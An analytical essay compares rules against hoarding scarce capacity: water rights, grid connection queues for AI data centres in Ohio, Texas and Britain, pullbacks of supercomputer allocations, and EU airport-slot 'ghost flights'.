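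This is speculation, but it is not hoarding, because the right is in use. The main objections are that outsiders profit and that farming towns may decline once the water leaves. A Colorado working group considered 19 ways to restrict such investment in water but could not agree on firm recommendations, and several later bills failed. A data-centre developer could speculate in the same way by renting its power connection to a cryptocurrency miner until an AI company offered more. That would at least put the power to use, although the miner might value it far less than the next firm in the queue.

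### Lending water without losing it

States have mostly dealt with wasteful use by excusing certain kinds of non-use. By 2016, courts in three of Colorado's water divisions had to ignore up to five years of reduced use in any ten if the holder took part in an approved programme to conserve water, leave fields unplanted, or bank water. A water bank makes water that holders can temporarily spare available to others. If the farmer in the example had grown the crop that needed less water for five years under such a programme, the court would still have credited her with 60 units a year.

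Temporary leases work similarly. A farmer can lend water to the Colorado Water Conservation Board, a state agency, which leaves it in the river for fish, and courts exclude those years when they measure the right. Groups of farmers can also take turns leaving fields dry and supply a city with the water they save. In 2015 the legislature barred courts from measuring a right's past consumption again once a court has measured it and approved a new use.

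These arrangements get water to someone who can use it without the owner permanently giving up the right. They also weaken the threat of loss, and the water-policy author Eric Kuhn warns that investors may buy farms hoping the government will pay them not to irrigate. The limit of five years in ten is a sensible safeguard because it accommodates a farmer with a temporary surplus but not an owner who never means to farm again.

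Other states have kept more of the old rule. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Water Right Relinquishment* (2025) still warns holders that they can lose all or part of a right if they choose to leave it unused for a long time. Yourek and colleagues suggest that the department consider more exemptions, so that holders are less afraid to trade.

A local programme in part of Kansas restricts how much groundwater farmers may pump. *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compared wells there with wells elsewhere from 2013 to 2023 and found that the restrictions cut the intensity of water use by 16% and pumping costs by $5.48 an acre. Farmers could evidently manage with less water, though they may not have used more because they feared forfeiting their rights. An advantage of a direct limit is that nobody can protect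 a right by pumping extra.

Grid connections would be harder to lend than water. A farmer can lend water for one summer and plant again the next year, but a firm that borrowed 200 megawatts would need a building to use the power in, and would be reluctant to build one if it had to give the power back after five years. The best borrower would be a neighbouring data centre that already had space and chips and lacked only power.

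## Can deposits and deadlines clear speculative data centres from the grid queue?

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator decided that new data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Texas had 474 gigawatts of requests in August 2026, and the next month the state dropped the largest charge its regulators had proposed in the spring.

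### Why one data centre files many requests

A developer usually starts by asking the local utility for a specific number of megawatts at a given site and date. Engineers check whether the nearby lines and substations could carry the load, then study in more detail which upgrades the grid needs and what they would cost. If the developer accepts the result, it signs an agreement, pledges money and waits for the utility to build. The site first draws power on a date called energisation, and a large campus may take several more years to reach its full demand.

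The result of each study depends on who else is in the queue. Suppose three developers each want 500 megawatts from a substation that has room for two of them. The engineers tell the third that it needs a new line costing $300 million. If the first developer then drops out, the third no longer needs the line, and the engineers have to redo the study. So a request nobody meant to carry out can delay real projects before anyone has built or reserved anything.

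Developers have good reasons to file more requests than they need. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist from a Washington think tank, reports waits of up to seven years for a connection in some regions. A developer also can't tell what a site will cost to connect until engineers have studied it, so filing in several places helps a developer that wants one data centre find the cheapest and fastest site. A speculator files because it may be able to sell a site with power to someone who is tired of waiting.

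Nobody knows how many of the requests are duplicates. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, does not keep a queue for large users. It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). In 2026 PJM required utilities to ask their large customers whether they were also applying elsewhere. It counts demand in the next few years as firm only if it is backed by a commitment, such as a construction agreement.

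The forecasts matter because utilities build to meet them. FERC's June order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), notes that the Chicago utility ComEd had asked PJM to add 11 gigawatts of future large-user demand by 2040 to its forecast, 6 gigawatts more than it had asked for a year earlier. If a utility builds a line for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for it.

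In Texas the requests can't all be real. They total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has ever had to supply at once (91.1 gigawatts, a record set in July 2026). *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) gives the June total, so the queue grew by 36 gigawatts in less than two months, while officials were still deciding how to screen requests.

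### What FERC asks of power plants

Speculative applications were a problem for power plant queues before they were one for data centres. Of the generating capacity that applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. FERC responded to this problem in July 2023 with Order 2023, which required grid operators to study generators in groups and applicants to put up money.

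Under the order's standard terms, the developer of a plant of 200 megawatts or more pays a study deposit of $250,000 and a readiness deposit of $500,000. The developer must show that it controls 90% of its site when it applies and all of it by the final study. The readiness deposit then rises to 5% of the developer's share of grid upgrade costs after the first group study, 10% at the final study and 20% when the developer signs a connection agreement. A developer whose share is $50 million has $2.5 million at stake, then $5 million, then $10 million.

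A developer that withdraws can lose similar amounts. The penalty starts at twice its study costs and rises to 20% of its upgrade costs after it has signed. The developer pays nothing if its departure doesn't affect the cost or timing of other projects, or if its own upgrade estimate has risen by 25% or more since the previous group study. The second exemption is sensible because a developer that leaves after getting bad news is using the study as intended. The rising deposit also gives a doubtful project a reason to leave before each stage. The bond that the FCC used for satellites until 2026 was supposed to do the same, but mostly didn't. Unlike a satellite operator under that bond, a generator gets new information just before each increase.

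The evidence that Order 2023 shortened the queues is suggestive but not strong. Berkeley Lab counted nearly 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting at the end of 2023 and about 2,300 a year later, a fall of roughly 12%. But some grid operators had stopped accepting applications while they dealt with their backlogs, which would have shrunk the queues anyway. The order had also not taken full effect everywhere. PJM's compliance plan was the last major one still pending when FERC acted on it in 2025, according to Utility Dive.

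### The federal orders on data centres

Order 2023 does not cover customers that only take power. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for them. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* summarises the proposal, which would have applied to facilities of 20 megawatts or more. The proposal called for standard study deposits, joint studies of large users and power plants, and a requirement that each large user pay the full cost of the grid upgrades it causes.

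On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. The orders suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts for a single site connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Each operator has to address whether readiness requirements should become stricter as a study proceeds, and whether applicants should disclose similar pending requests. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* also lists non-refundable application fees among the safeguards FERC raised.

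The formal applicant is often a utility acting for the data centre, which makes disclosure less reliable. A utility in Ohio knows about a parallel request in Virginia only if its customer mentions it. To catch customers that don't disclose such requests, someone would have to compare different utilities' lists.

FERC also wants large users to sign cost recovery agreements. The user, or the utility on its behalf, would promise a minimum payment towards the cost of the transmission system, with security based on the megawatts requested. If the data centre never opened, the security would cover the cost of the lines so that other customers didn't have to pay it through their bills. FERC did not set the amount and asked for advice on how to do so.

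Two of FERC's other suggestions may reduce duplicate applications without penalising anyone. It found that a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days, and it wants operators to publish searchable estimates of the upgrade costs for each large connection. A developer that can learn within three months what a site's upgrades will cost has less reason to apply for five other sites as insurance, and so is less likely to be mistaken for a speculator. These changes won't discourage actual speculators, who would welcome faster studies.

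The operators' replies were due on August 17, but operators preparing new proposals could ask to postpone theirs until November 16, according to National Law Review. Meanwhile, FERC ruled on an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. This limits the penalties a federal condition can carry. States regulate retail electricity service, so they hold much of the authority to make a data centre pay for idle capacity.

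Five operators then filed reforms, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM's is the most relevant to hoarding. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) says the plan would move stricter readiness and financial requirements to an earlier stage, after a quick first screening. Applicants would therefore have some idea of their costs before deciding whether to commit money. This is better than requiring a deposit with each application, which would make a developer with four possible sites pay for all four just to find out which one works.

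Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the plan would slow down new power plants and customer connections. Studying the two together carries that risk, because a speculative data centre that drops out could disrupt the study of a power plant as well as its neighbours. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by about mid-March 2027.

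The other operators are further from meeting FERC's standard. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' rules in mid-2026 with FERC's five areas of reform and judged that only 6 of the 30 pairings of operator and area plausibly met the standard. The operators did worst on protecting other customers from the costs of large users.

### Paying for 85% in Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry any more. Requests kept growing, reaching about 30 gigawatts. Its July 2025 tariff applies to new data centres of more than 25 megawatts. Each must show that it is financially sound and sign a contract for up to twelve years, including four in which its reserved capacity increases in stages. Each month it must pay for at least 85% of the capacity reserved for that stage, even if it uses less, and it owes an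 exit fee if it cancels.

This minimum bill works like a holding fee, except that it adds nothing to an active user's bill. A data centre that reserves 500 megawatts and draws 450 pays for 450, as it would without the minimum. If it draws none, it pays for 425.

It also discourages a milder kind of hoarding, in which a firm that expects to use 350 megawatts reserves 500 to be safe. Under the tariff, the firm would pay for 75 megawatts it didn't need. If it reserved 412 instead, its minimum charge would cover only the 350 it expects to use, and 88 megawatts would be available to someone else.

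After the tariff took effect, requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The drop is the clearest sign from any of these schemes that a price on idle capacity drives requests away, though the missing 17 gigawatts were not necessarily all speculative. The list had built up during a freeze of more than two years, and some projects would have been abandoned in that time but left on the list. Other developers may have taken real projects to a state with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast that developers will build more than 40 gigawatts of data centres with on-site power plants. Nobody can say how much of the 17 gigawatts moved without tracking individual companies across utilities' lists.

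Whether a project that leaves AEP Ohio's queue is dropped or moves to another state hardly matters to the remaining applicants, because its place opens up either way. The difference is important for the country as a whole, though. If states adopt strict tests one after another, each state's queue will shrink, but some states will only have sent the same projects elsewhere.

### Texas loosens its terms

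Texas's Senate Bill 6, which took effect on June 20, 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to write connection standards for sites of more than 75 megawatts. The law makes large users pay an initial study fee of at least $100,000 and contribute to the cost of their connection. Applicants must also tell their utility about similar requests they are pursuing elsewhere in the state.

The commission published a strict draft in March 2026. Particle.news' *Texas Regulators Propose Strict Interconnection Rules for 75‑MW‑Plus Power Users* reports that studies would have cost at least $100,000 for sites below 250 megawatts and $300,000 for larger ones. Before a study began, the developer would have had to prove control of its site and put up security of $50,000 per megawatt. It would also have had to pay a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. If it withdrew or missed its milestones,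 it would have lost 80% of the remaining security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer would have recovered the full security after five years of operation.

The rule the commission adopted on September 18 is much milder. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) describes the main changes, and DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) confirms that the commission removed the non-refundable fee and extended the energisation deadlines.

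| | Draft, March 2026 | Final rule, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee for a 500-megawatt site | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Non-refundable fee | $50,000 per megawatt | None |
| Delay before the utility reports unused capacity to ERCOT | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security after that report | 20% returned to the developer | All returned, after unpaid bills |

The last row shows a change in the security's purpose. The draft made it a performance bond, because a developer that failed to build would lose most of it, but under the final rule it only guarantees that the developer pays its bills. A company that has reserved 500 megawatts, built nothing and paid its invoices can get the full security back.

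The longer delay helps honest developers whose transformers are late, and six months was probably too short in 2026. But the commission gave every developer the same two years. It could have kept the six-month limit and granted more time to developers that could show equipment orders and site progress, much as Colorado's water courts do with unbuilt reservoirs. A developer due to energise in January 2029 can leave its capacity idle until January 2031 before the utility has to report it.

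The law may also protect a holder that has paid. A House committee's version of Texas Senate Bill 6 required a utility that accepted a qualifying payment to preserve the customer's contracted capacity unless it later refunded the money. This protection gives lenders the certainty they want before they finance a data centre, but it also means that a small payment can give a speculator a secure option on grid capacity.

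Texas is relying on inspection instead. In June its regulators approved a plan to study large users in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. ERCOT was originally due to classify the projects in August 2026 and finish the transmission plan in autumn 2027 (The Energy Mag, *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests*, 2026). But in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the queue, and ERCOT delayed the batch (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests*, 2026).

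Abbott's order covered every data centre in the queue. Novaknown reports that ERCOT officials later described an audit of about 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centres, with a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts, or about two-fifths of the queue. The officials meant to verify these projects before any studies began. An audit can find fake projects even when a rich applicant is willing to pay a deposit. But it has to be repeated as new applications arrive, and it delays real applicants.

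The final rule is recent and the audit began before it, so any fall in the Texas queue in the coming months will be hard to attribute to either one.

### What 500 megawatts would cost to hold

A speculative developer might reserve 500 megawatts and never build. For comparison, a real project of that size would cost $5 billion for the building and its power and cooling equipment, at an assumed $10 million per megawatt, and $17.5 billion in total once filled with chips. These are round assumptions, and actual costs vary a good deal.

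Under the Texas draft, the developer would have paid a $300,000 study fee and a $25 million non-refundable fee. It would also have put up $25 million in security and lost $20 million of that, for a total loss of $45.3 million. Under the final rule, it pays a $100,000 study fee and gets its security back, minus anything it owes for work the utility has already done. This assumes the security is still $25 million. In both cases, a surety that charged 2% a year would add $500,000 a year to the developer's costs.

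The Ohio bill depends on the charge for using the wires, since customers there buy their electricity separately. At a hypothetical rate of $10 per kilowatt per month, 425 megawatts costs $4.25 million a month, or $51 million a year. Eight years at the full amount cost $408 million. If bills average half that amount during the four build-up years, those years add $102 million.

| Terms | Cost of holding 500 megawatts and never building | Share of $5 billion building | Share of $17.5 billion with chips |
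|---|---|---|---|
| Texas final rule | $0.1 million | 0.002% | 0.0006% |
| Texas draft | $45.3 million | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Ohio minimum bill, twelve years | $510 million | 10% | 2.9% |

The Ohio figure is the most a holder would pay if it kept the contract to the end; one that gave up sooner would owe the exit fee instead. The two states still treat speculation very differently. A speculator in Texas who sees a 1% chance of selling a powered site for a $50 million profit has an expected gain of $500,000, five times the study fee. In Ohio, the same speculator would need to find a buyer before the bills began.

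Neither scheme is certain to make a large AI company give up a site it wants to keep from a competitor. A bill of $51 million a year is a small part of what such a company spends on computing. If the company pays, AEP Ohio's other customers don't have to cover the cost of the wires, but the next data centre in line still can't use them. A minimum bill therefore protects households more reliably than it frees capacity. To do both, a utility would need the right to take back capacity that a customer has paid for but left unused for several years.

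### Britain's two gates

British officials chose to reorder the grid queue rather than charge for places in it. By 2025 more than 700 gigawatts of projects were waiting, several times what the country could use. Under reforms that the regulator, Ofgem, approved in April 2025, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) gives a firm connection date and location only to projects that pass Gate 2. To pass, a project must show that it is ready, mainly by having rights to its land or making enough progress towards planning permission. A power plant or battery must also fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs. Projects that fail can stay at Gate 1 without a date.

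In December 2025 NESO announced the new grid queue, which contains 283 gigawatts of generation and storage. Well over half of the old queue lost its place. This is poor evidence of how much of the old queue was speculative, because many of the projects, especially batteries, exceeded the capacity the plan called for. A serious battery developer with land, planning permission and money could still lose its place.

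The planning test does not limit the number of data centres, which mostly had to show that they were ready. Their queue grew fast while the reforms took shape. Ofgem put requests from electricity users at about 41 gigawatts in November 2024 and 125 gigawatts in June 2025. In early 2026 it said that around 140 data-centre projects wanted about 50 gigawatts, more than Britain's peak demand, and asked for views on tougher tests. Some of this growth came from real enthusiasm for AI. But a test based mainly on land is weak when land is cheap compared with the connection, because a field with a date for a grid connection can be worth many times as much as the same field without one.

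### Ways around the tests

Land rights are the easiest test to satisfy without much commitment. FERC's rules let generators use an option to buy or lease a site, which costs far less than the site itself. If an option on a suitable field costs $200,000, a developer can hold twenty for $4 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $5 billion data centre. An authority could ask for a larger interest in the land as the project advances, and check that two applicants aren't relying on the same field.

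Duplicate requests are harder to find when a different company files each one. Under the Texas audit, projects that fail to disclose their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A grid operator could use those disclosures to add together the megawatts requested by related parties, as Congress did with mining claims.

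The minimum bill is also less effective against shell companies. The authority already holds the deposit when a project fails, but a company whose only asset is a field can default on a bill of $51 million a year. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and the credit support in FERC's proposed agreements would help with it.

A developer might also switch on a small part of the site and keep the whole connection. Under a rule that only asks whether the site has energised, one 20-megawatt hall could hold a 500-megawatt connection. In Texas the two-year limit applies to the energisation schedule as a whole, so whether this would work there depends largely on whether the developer's schedule commits it to a number of megawatts or only to a date. The Ohio bill closes this gap, because a site with a 500-megawatt connection that draws only 20 megawatts still pays for 425.

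Selling a place in the queue is partly legitimate. FERC's standard procedures let a generator's place pass to a new owner only with the specific project, and only if the connection point stays the same. This prevents trade in queue places alone, but a developer can still put a project into a company and sell the company, as many do in their normal business. An authority could allow such sales but apply the lessons from spectrum and mining by keeping the original deadline running and holding the seller's security until the buyer replaces it.

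### Small developers and large deposits

The usual objection to these tests is that they favour richer developers. A large technology company can easily put up $25 million at each of ten sites, while a new developer may have to choose just one.

A deposit of half a percent of a data centre's cost excludes few projects that would have been built, because a developer that can't raise $25 million is unlikely to raise $5 billion. Timing is more of a problem, since lenders want to see a grid connection before they commit and the utility wants to see money before it grants one. A deposit that starts small and grows after each study, as in Order 2023, largely solves this, because the developer can show lenders the results of each study before paying the next instalment.

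The twelve-year bill is harder on small firms. A company that will use the data centre itself can promise to pay for the power, but one that builds for tenants can't safely do so until it has signed a tenant. The utility could accept a tenant's contract in place of some of the security. FERC proposed a similar option for generators, letting them show a contract for their output instead of paying a deposit, but its final order kept only the deposits. Contracts are harder to check than cash and easier to fake, but unlike cash they show that somebody intends to use the capacity.

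Lower charges don't necessarily help small developers either. The flat fee in Texas works out at about $1,330 per megawatt for a 75-megawatt site, $200 per megawatt for a 500-megawatt site and $50 per megawatt for a 2,000-megawatt campus. The largest applicants pay the least for each megawatt they request, and a small developer with a real project has to wait behind them.

Flexible service might help small firms more than any discount. FERC wants grid operators to offer it to large users that can cut their demand when the grid is strained, and to let others start on an interim basis while the utility builds the upgrades they need. A small firm with such service could use capacity that a larger firm has reserved but doesn't yet need. The larger firm would keep its right to the power and take it back when its own building was ready. The small firm would need backup power for the hours when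 the grid is full, and might not find a lender because it could lose its supply. If it could accept these limits, it would no longer have to wait because of an idle reservation nearby.

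## Do use requirements work for shared computing time?

Public computing centres have taken unused time back from research projects for more than twenty years. The rules take little work to administer, and the next project can use the recovered time without building anything first. But some of the rules give projects a reason to run pointless jobs. Airlines described a similar problem in the winter of 2021–22, when they complained that they had to make unnecessary flights to keep their airport slots.

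### Hours that nobody can save up

A supercomputer consists of thousands of linked computers called nodes. Centres usually award time in node-hours, or in GPU-hours where the AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) matter most. Researchers apply for time much as they apply for grants. INCITE, a US Energy Department programme for very large projects, will award up to 60% of the available time on the supercomputers Frontier and Aurora in 2027. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) describes a second programme, ALCC, which awards 10% to 30% of the time on each machine it covers.

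Demand for these awards exceeds supply. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, reports that INCITE applicants for 2025 asked for about 2.4 times the time available, and that 92% of the proposals had merit. In Britain, the *AI open access call* (2026) offered projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine in Bristol. Applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and officials could use a partial lottery to choose among the good ones. Every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

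Nobody can store computing time. Suppose a machine supplies 12 million node-hours a year, and the centre awards all of them. If projects use only 4 million in the first six months, 2 million hours are lost. The projects still hold claims to 8 million, but the machine can supply only 6 million more that year. Centres therefore rarely let people carry hours over. Sigma2's *Reporting of underusage* tells Norwegian researchers that they cannot move unused time to another period.

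A slow project does not necessarily leave the machine idle, though, because a program called a scheduler assigns free nodes to whoever has a job waiting. An unused award is therefore less harmful than an unused grid connection, at least at first. Unused awards become harmful when the groups with work to do have run out of hours, or when all the slow projects try to use theirs at the end of the year.

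NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, reports how projects used their GPU time in 2024 in *Allocation Reductions*. On April 1, 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their original award and another 7% had already done so, so about two-thirds were behind. By October 1, about 36% were behind and 24% had already used 90% or more.

### What the centres take back

NERSC takes computing time back from projects that use it too slowly. In 2005 it took a quarter of the unused balance from projects that had used less than 25% of their time by early June, and half from those under 10%, according to Verdier's announcement, *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7* (2005). By 2024 it was making cuts three times a year and comparing each project's use with the plan in its application. In an example from NERSC (2024), a project with 10,000 node-hours that planned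 to use 2,500 in the first quarter but used only 1,000 would lose half the shortfall, or 750 node-hours. The hours go to the Energy Department managers responsible for that field of research, who give them to other projects. A project that later needs more time can ask for it.

Other centres make larger cuts. The table shows what a project with 100,000 hours would lose at the first review if it had used 9,000. The figures for NERSC and NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, are based on a project that had planned to use 25% of its hours each quarter.

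| Centre or programme | First review | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC (2024 formula) | After 3 months | 8,000 |
| NLR | After 3 months | 13,750 |
| ALCC (2026–27) | After 4 months | 22,750 |
| INCITE at Argonne | After 4 months | Up to 27,300 |
| LUMI | After 6 months | 40,000 |

The ALCC figure comes from the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, which sets a second, harsher cut for March 2027. The Argonne figure comes from ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, under which a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by September can lose up to three-quarters of what remains. Argonne treats its percentages as maximums and discusses each case with the researchers.

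LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has the simplest rule. After six months, it cuts a project to 60% of its award unless the project has used more than 40% (LUMI, 2026). EuroHPC, the European body that helps run such machines, wants all its centres to make similar cuts, partly to avoid a rush in projects' final months. The rule exempts industrial projects.

Holders usually get a warning, unlike the Locke family, who lost their gravel claims without one. After three months, LUMI warns any project that has used less than 20% of its allocation. CEA's *Project accounting* describes an even gentler system in France. The centre checks usage monthly, emails projects that are 30 to 59 days behind steady use, and deducts 30 days' worth of hours only from those more than 60 days behind.

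None of these centres needs a bond, because taking back part of an unused award is usually enough of a penalty. A research group cannot sell its hours and seldom gains much by keeping them from a rival, so idle hours are worth little to it except as a reserve. The effect of the cuts on research output is harder to determine. NERSC's projects caught up during 2024, but many would have done so anyway as their software became ready. A fair test would compare them with similar projects that faced no cuts.

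### Cuts that reward waste

A large cut at a fixed threshold can reward projects for wasting hours. Suppose a LUMI project with 100,000 hours has used 30,000 after six months. The cut would leave it with 30,000. If it first uses just over 10,000 more, even on useless jobs, it passes the 40% mark and has almost 60,000 left. Under NERSC's 2024 formula, a project that wastes 1,000 hours before a review avoids a cut of only 500, so at that review it would have been better off leaving them unused. LUMI could remove most of the temptation to waste hours by taking back a share of the shortfall, as NERSC did.

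A rule that compares a project's use with its own plan has a different loophole. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* compares two projects that each have 100,000 units for the year and use 9,000 in the first quarter. One had planned to use 25,000 and loses more than half that amount. The other had planned to use 10,000 and loses nothing. NLR intends this to encourage realistic forecasts, and it does, but a group can protect itself by planning to use very little until the last quarter. If enough groups did that, they would create the rush the rule is meant to prevent. NERSC says it will talk to users early in the year if their combined plans put too much work in one quarter.

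Britain's AI Research Resource, the programme that includes Isambard-AI, relies more on short awards and steady pacing. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers small firms 20,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep about nine chips running continuously. A firm can't defer its start once it has the award. If it uses more than 90%, it can ask for another 50%. This is a good reward because extra hours are worthless to a firm with nothing more to run. Larger projects face usage quotas over their lifetime. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model* explains that a project spending a year's allocation in one month would be unfair to other users.

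Quick approval also gives firms less reason to keep a reserve. UKRI, the public research funder, aims to give these firms access within two weeks of applying. Through the EU's AI Factories, which support companies developing AI, LUMI offers experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours with approval in four working days.

### Four meanings of "use"

Each of these rules depends on a measure of use, and the easiest to collect is hours reserved. Under IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy*, the Czech centre charges a project from the moment the scheduler assigns it nodes, whether or not they calculate anything. This is a fair way to bill, because nobody else can use those nodes, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of use. A group could reserve 100 nodes for a weekend, run nothing and record 4,800 node-hours. Data on processor activity or power draw would show that the nodes had been idle.

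A centre can instead count only the hours in which chips are running. The University of Florida's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* goes further and ends any job that leaves a GPU assigned to it idle. The university says this has shortened queues, but also that some users "have found ways to run fake workloads". This takes little skill, because the utilisation figure that Nvidia's standard tool reports is the share of time in which any program is running on the chip. A trivial calculation in an endless loop can keep it near 100%. Power draw would again reveal the fake workload, since such a loop uses far less electricity than training a model.

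Counting the arithmetic performed would catch the loop, but not a holder who multiplies huge tables of random numbers all night, because the chip really does perform that arithmetic. To catch that, an auditor would have to look at the program, its data and what it saved. A genuine training run leaves a series of saved models that normally improve, while the random multiplication leaves nothing anyone would keep. The holder might then train a real model that nobody wants, and no meter could distinguish that from useful training. Proposals for training-run quotas, which do not yet exist, would have to deal with this too, since arithmetic is the natural unit for them.

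A use requirement that counts arithmetic or hours also penalises efficiency. NERSC awarded GlueX, a particle-physics experiment, 200,000 node-hours for 2025. According to a message to colleagues at Jefferson Lab (2025), the team improved its software early in the year, processed all the data it had planned to and had used only 86,000 node-hours by December. Its award for 2026 was 50,000, far less than it had asked for. The project leader guessed that the low use was part of the reason, though he thought 50,000 would nearly be enough. A group that believed him would have a reason to leave its code slow, just as a farmer might keep flooding her fields to protect a water right.

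The public pays for useful results, which are the hardest to judge. A paper may appear two years after the computing, and a failed experiment can be worth running. A group could also split one finding into three papers or claim credit for work it did on another machine. Expert reviewers can catch some of this by asking which jobs produced which result and rerunning a few. This review is too slow for a six-month cut, but it suits deciding whether to renew an award.

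Companies have the same trouble with their internal quotas. *Sharing research compute* describes "utilization code yellow" sprints at Google in which programme managers encouraged people to use more computing until they had filled their allocations. Teams with spare quota could fill it with low-value searches for slightly better model settings. The document is unsigned, so it is weak evidence about Google, but the incentive it describes is real. Such waste would now displace a lot of other work. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says of Google's own AI chips that "every TPU has three suitors".

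### Airlines and the 80% rule

Airport slots are the closest parallel that has been tested at a large scale. A slot is permission to take off or land at a busy airport at a set time, and like a node-hour, it can't be saved for later. Under EU rules, an airline that uses a series of slots less than 80% of the time over a six-month season risks losing the series to a rival (Fortune, 2022). When demand is low, the airline may be better off flying a nearly empty plane than giving up a slot it will want next year.

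The EU suspended the rule in March 2020, during the pandemic. *‘Ghost flights’* (Soone, 2022) reports that by December the European Commission was proposing to bring it back with a 40% threshold. The threshold for the winter of 2021–22 was 50%. Carsten Spohr, the head of Lufthansa, said that even this would force his airline to make 18,000 "extra, unnecessary flights", according to City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims*.

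Spohr's rivals did not believe him. Ryanair said Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply (Business Traveller, 2022). Lufthansa replied that it had never spoken of "ghost flights", and Spohr's phrase could describe planes with a fair number of passengers. Routes' *Europe ‘Ghost Flight’ Debate Intensifies* reports that European traffic in early January 2022 was at 77% of its 2019 level, above the 50% threshold. So the average airline had little need to fly empty planes, though demand on particular Lufthansa routes may have been much weaker.

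The British figures are more useful because they cover periods with and without the rule. Travel Weekly's *CAA figures show more than 14,000 ‘ghost flights’ amid pandemic* counts 14,472 departures (about 760 a month) with less than 10% of their seats filled between March 2020 and September 2021, when airlines did not have to fly to keep their slots. Britain brought back a 50% threshold in October 2021. Mellor's (2022) *Airlines are wasting fuel on 500 ‘ghost flights’ in the UK* reports about 500 such flights a month from then until December.

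Near-empty flights were therefore more common without the rule than with it. This doesn't show that the rule caused none of them, since passengers were returning in late 2021 and would have filled some planes anyway. But thousands of near-empty flights must have had a purpose other than meeting the rule. Noakes (2022), in *Data reveals thousands of pandemic 'ghost flights'*, points out that many would have carried heavy cargo. Airlines also sometimes fly empty just to move a plane. National Observer reports an average of 130 completely empty flights a month since 2019, with little change before, during and after the travel restrictions.

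Similarly, a computing centre may not be able to tell why a GPU is doing little. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, attributes some of its idle GPUs to inefficient jobs. A badly written program that makes a chip wait for data can look much like a fake one run only to meet a use requirement. The badly written program's owner needs help more than a penalty.

Shared computing is in one respect more vulnerable to faked use than aviation. An airline pays for fuel and a crew every time it flies an empty plane, while a researcher with a free award who runs a fake job uses up only hours that the centre was about to take back. However, a research group could let a colleague use its spare hours, if the centre allowed it, more easily than an airline could find passengers for an empty flight.

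The EU's relief applied to every airline, which made sense because the cause affected them all. LUMI did something similar on a small scale when it delayed its cuts for everyone after an upgrade caused problems with the file system (*Resource cutter postponed by 1 month*). But when a group's own software is late, the centre has to look at the individual case, as Argonne does.

### Lending idle capacity

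Runway, which trains AI models to generate video, lets each team keep its guaranteed quota of chips but lends out any idle part through a shared queue. When the owner wants the chips back, the system stops the borrower's job. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, report that this raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. The figure is the company's own and comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

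The borrower bears the risk that the owner will reclaim the chips. If it saves its progress every hour, it loses at most an hour's work, which is tolerable for a short experiment. Moving chips between separate systems takes longer. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes lending researchers the chips that serve customers at busier times of day, with each transfer taking 20 to 60 minutes. That is still easier than borrowing a grid connection, which is useless without a building.

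Lending also removes the owner's reason to fake activity, because the owner keeps its right however little it uses. But if managers cut a team's quota the next year because others borrowed so much of it, the team will start running useless jobs to fill its quota.

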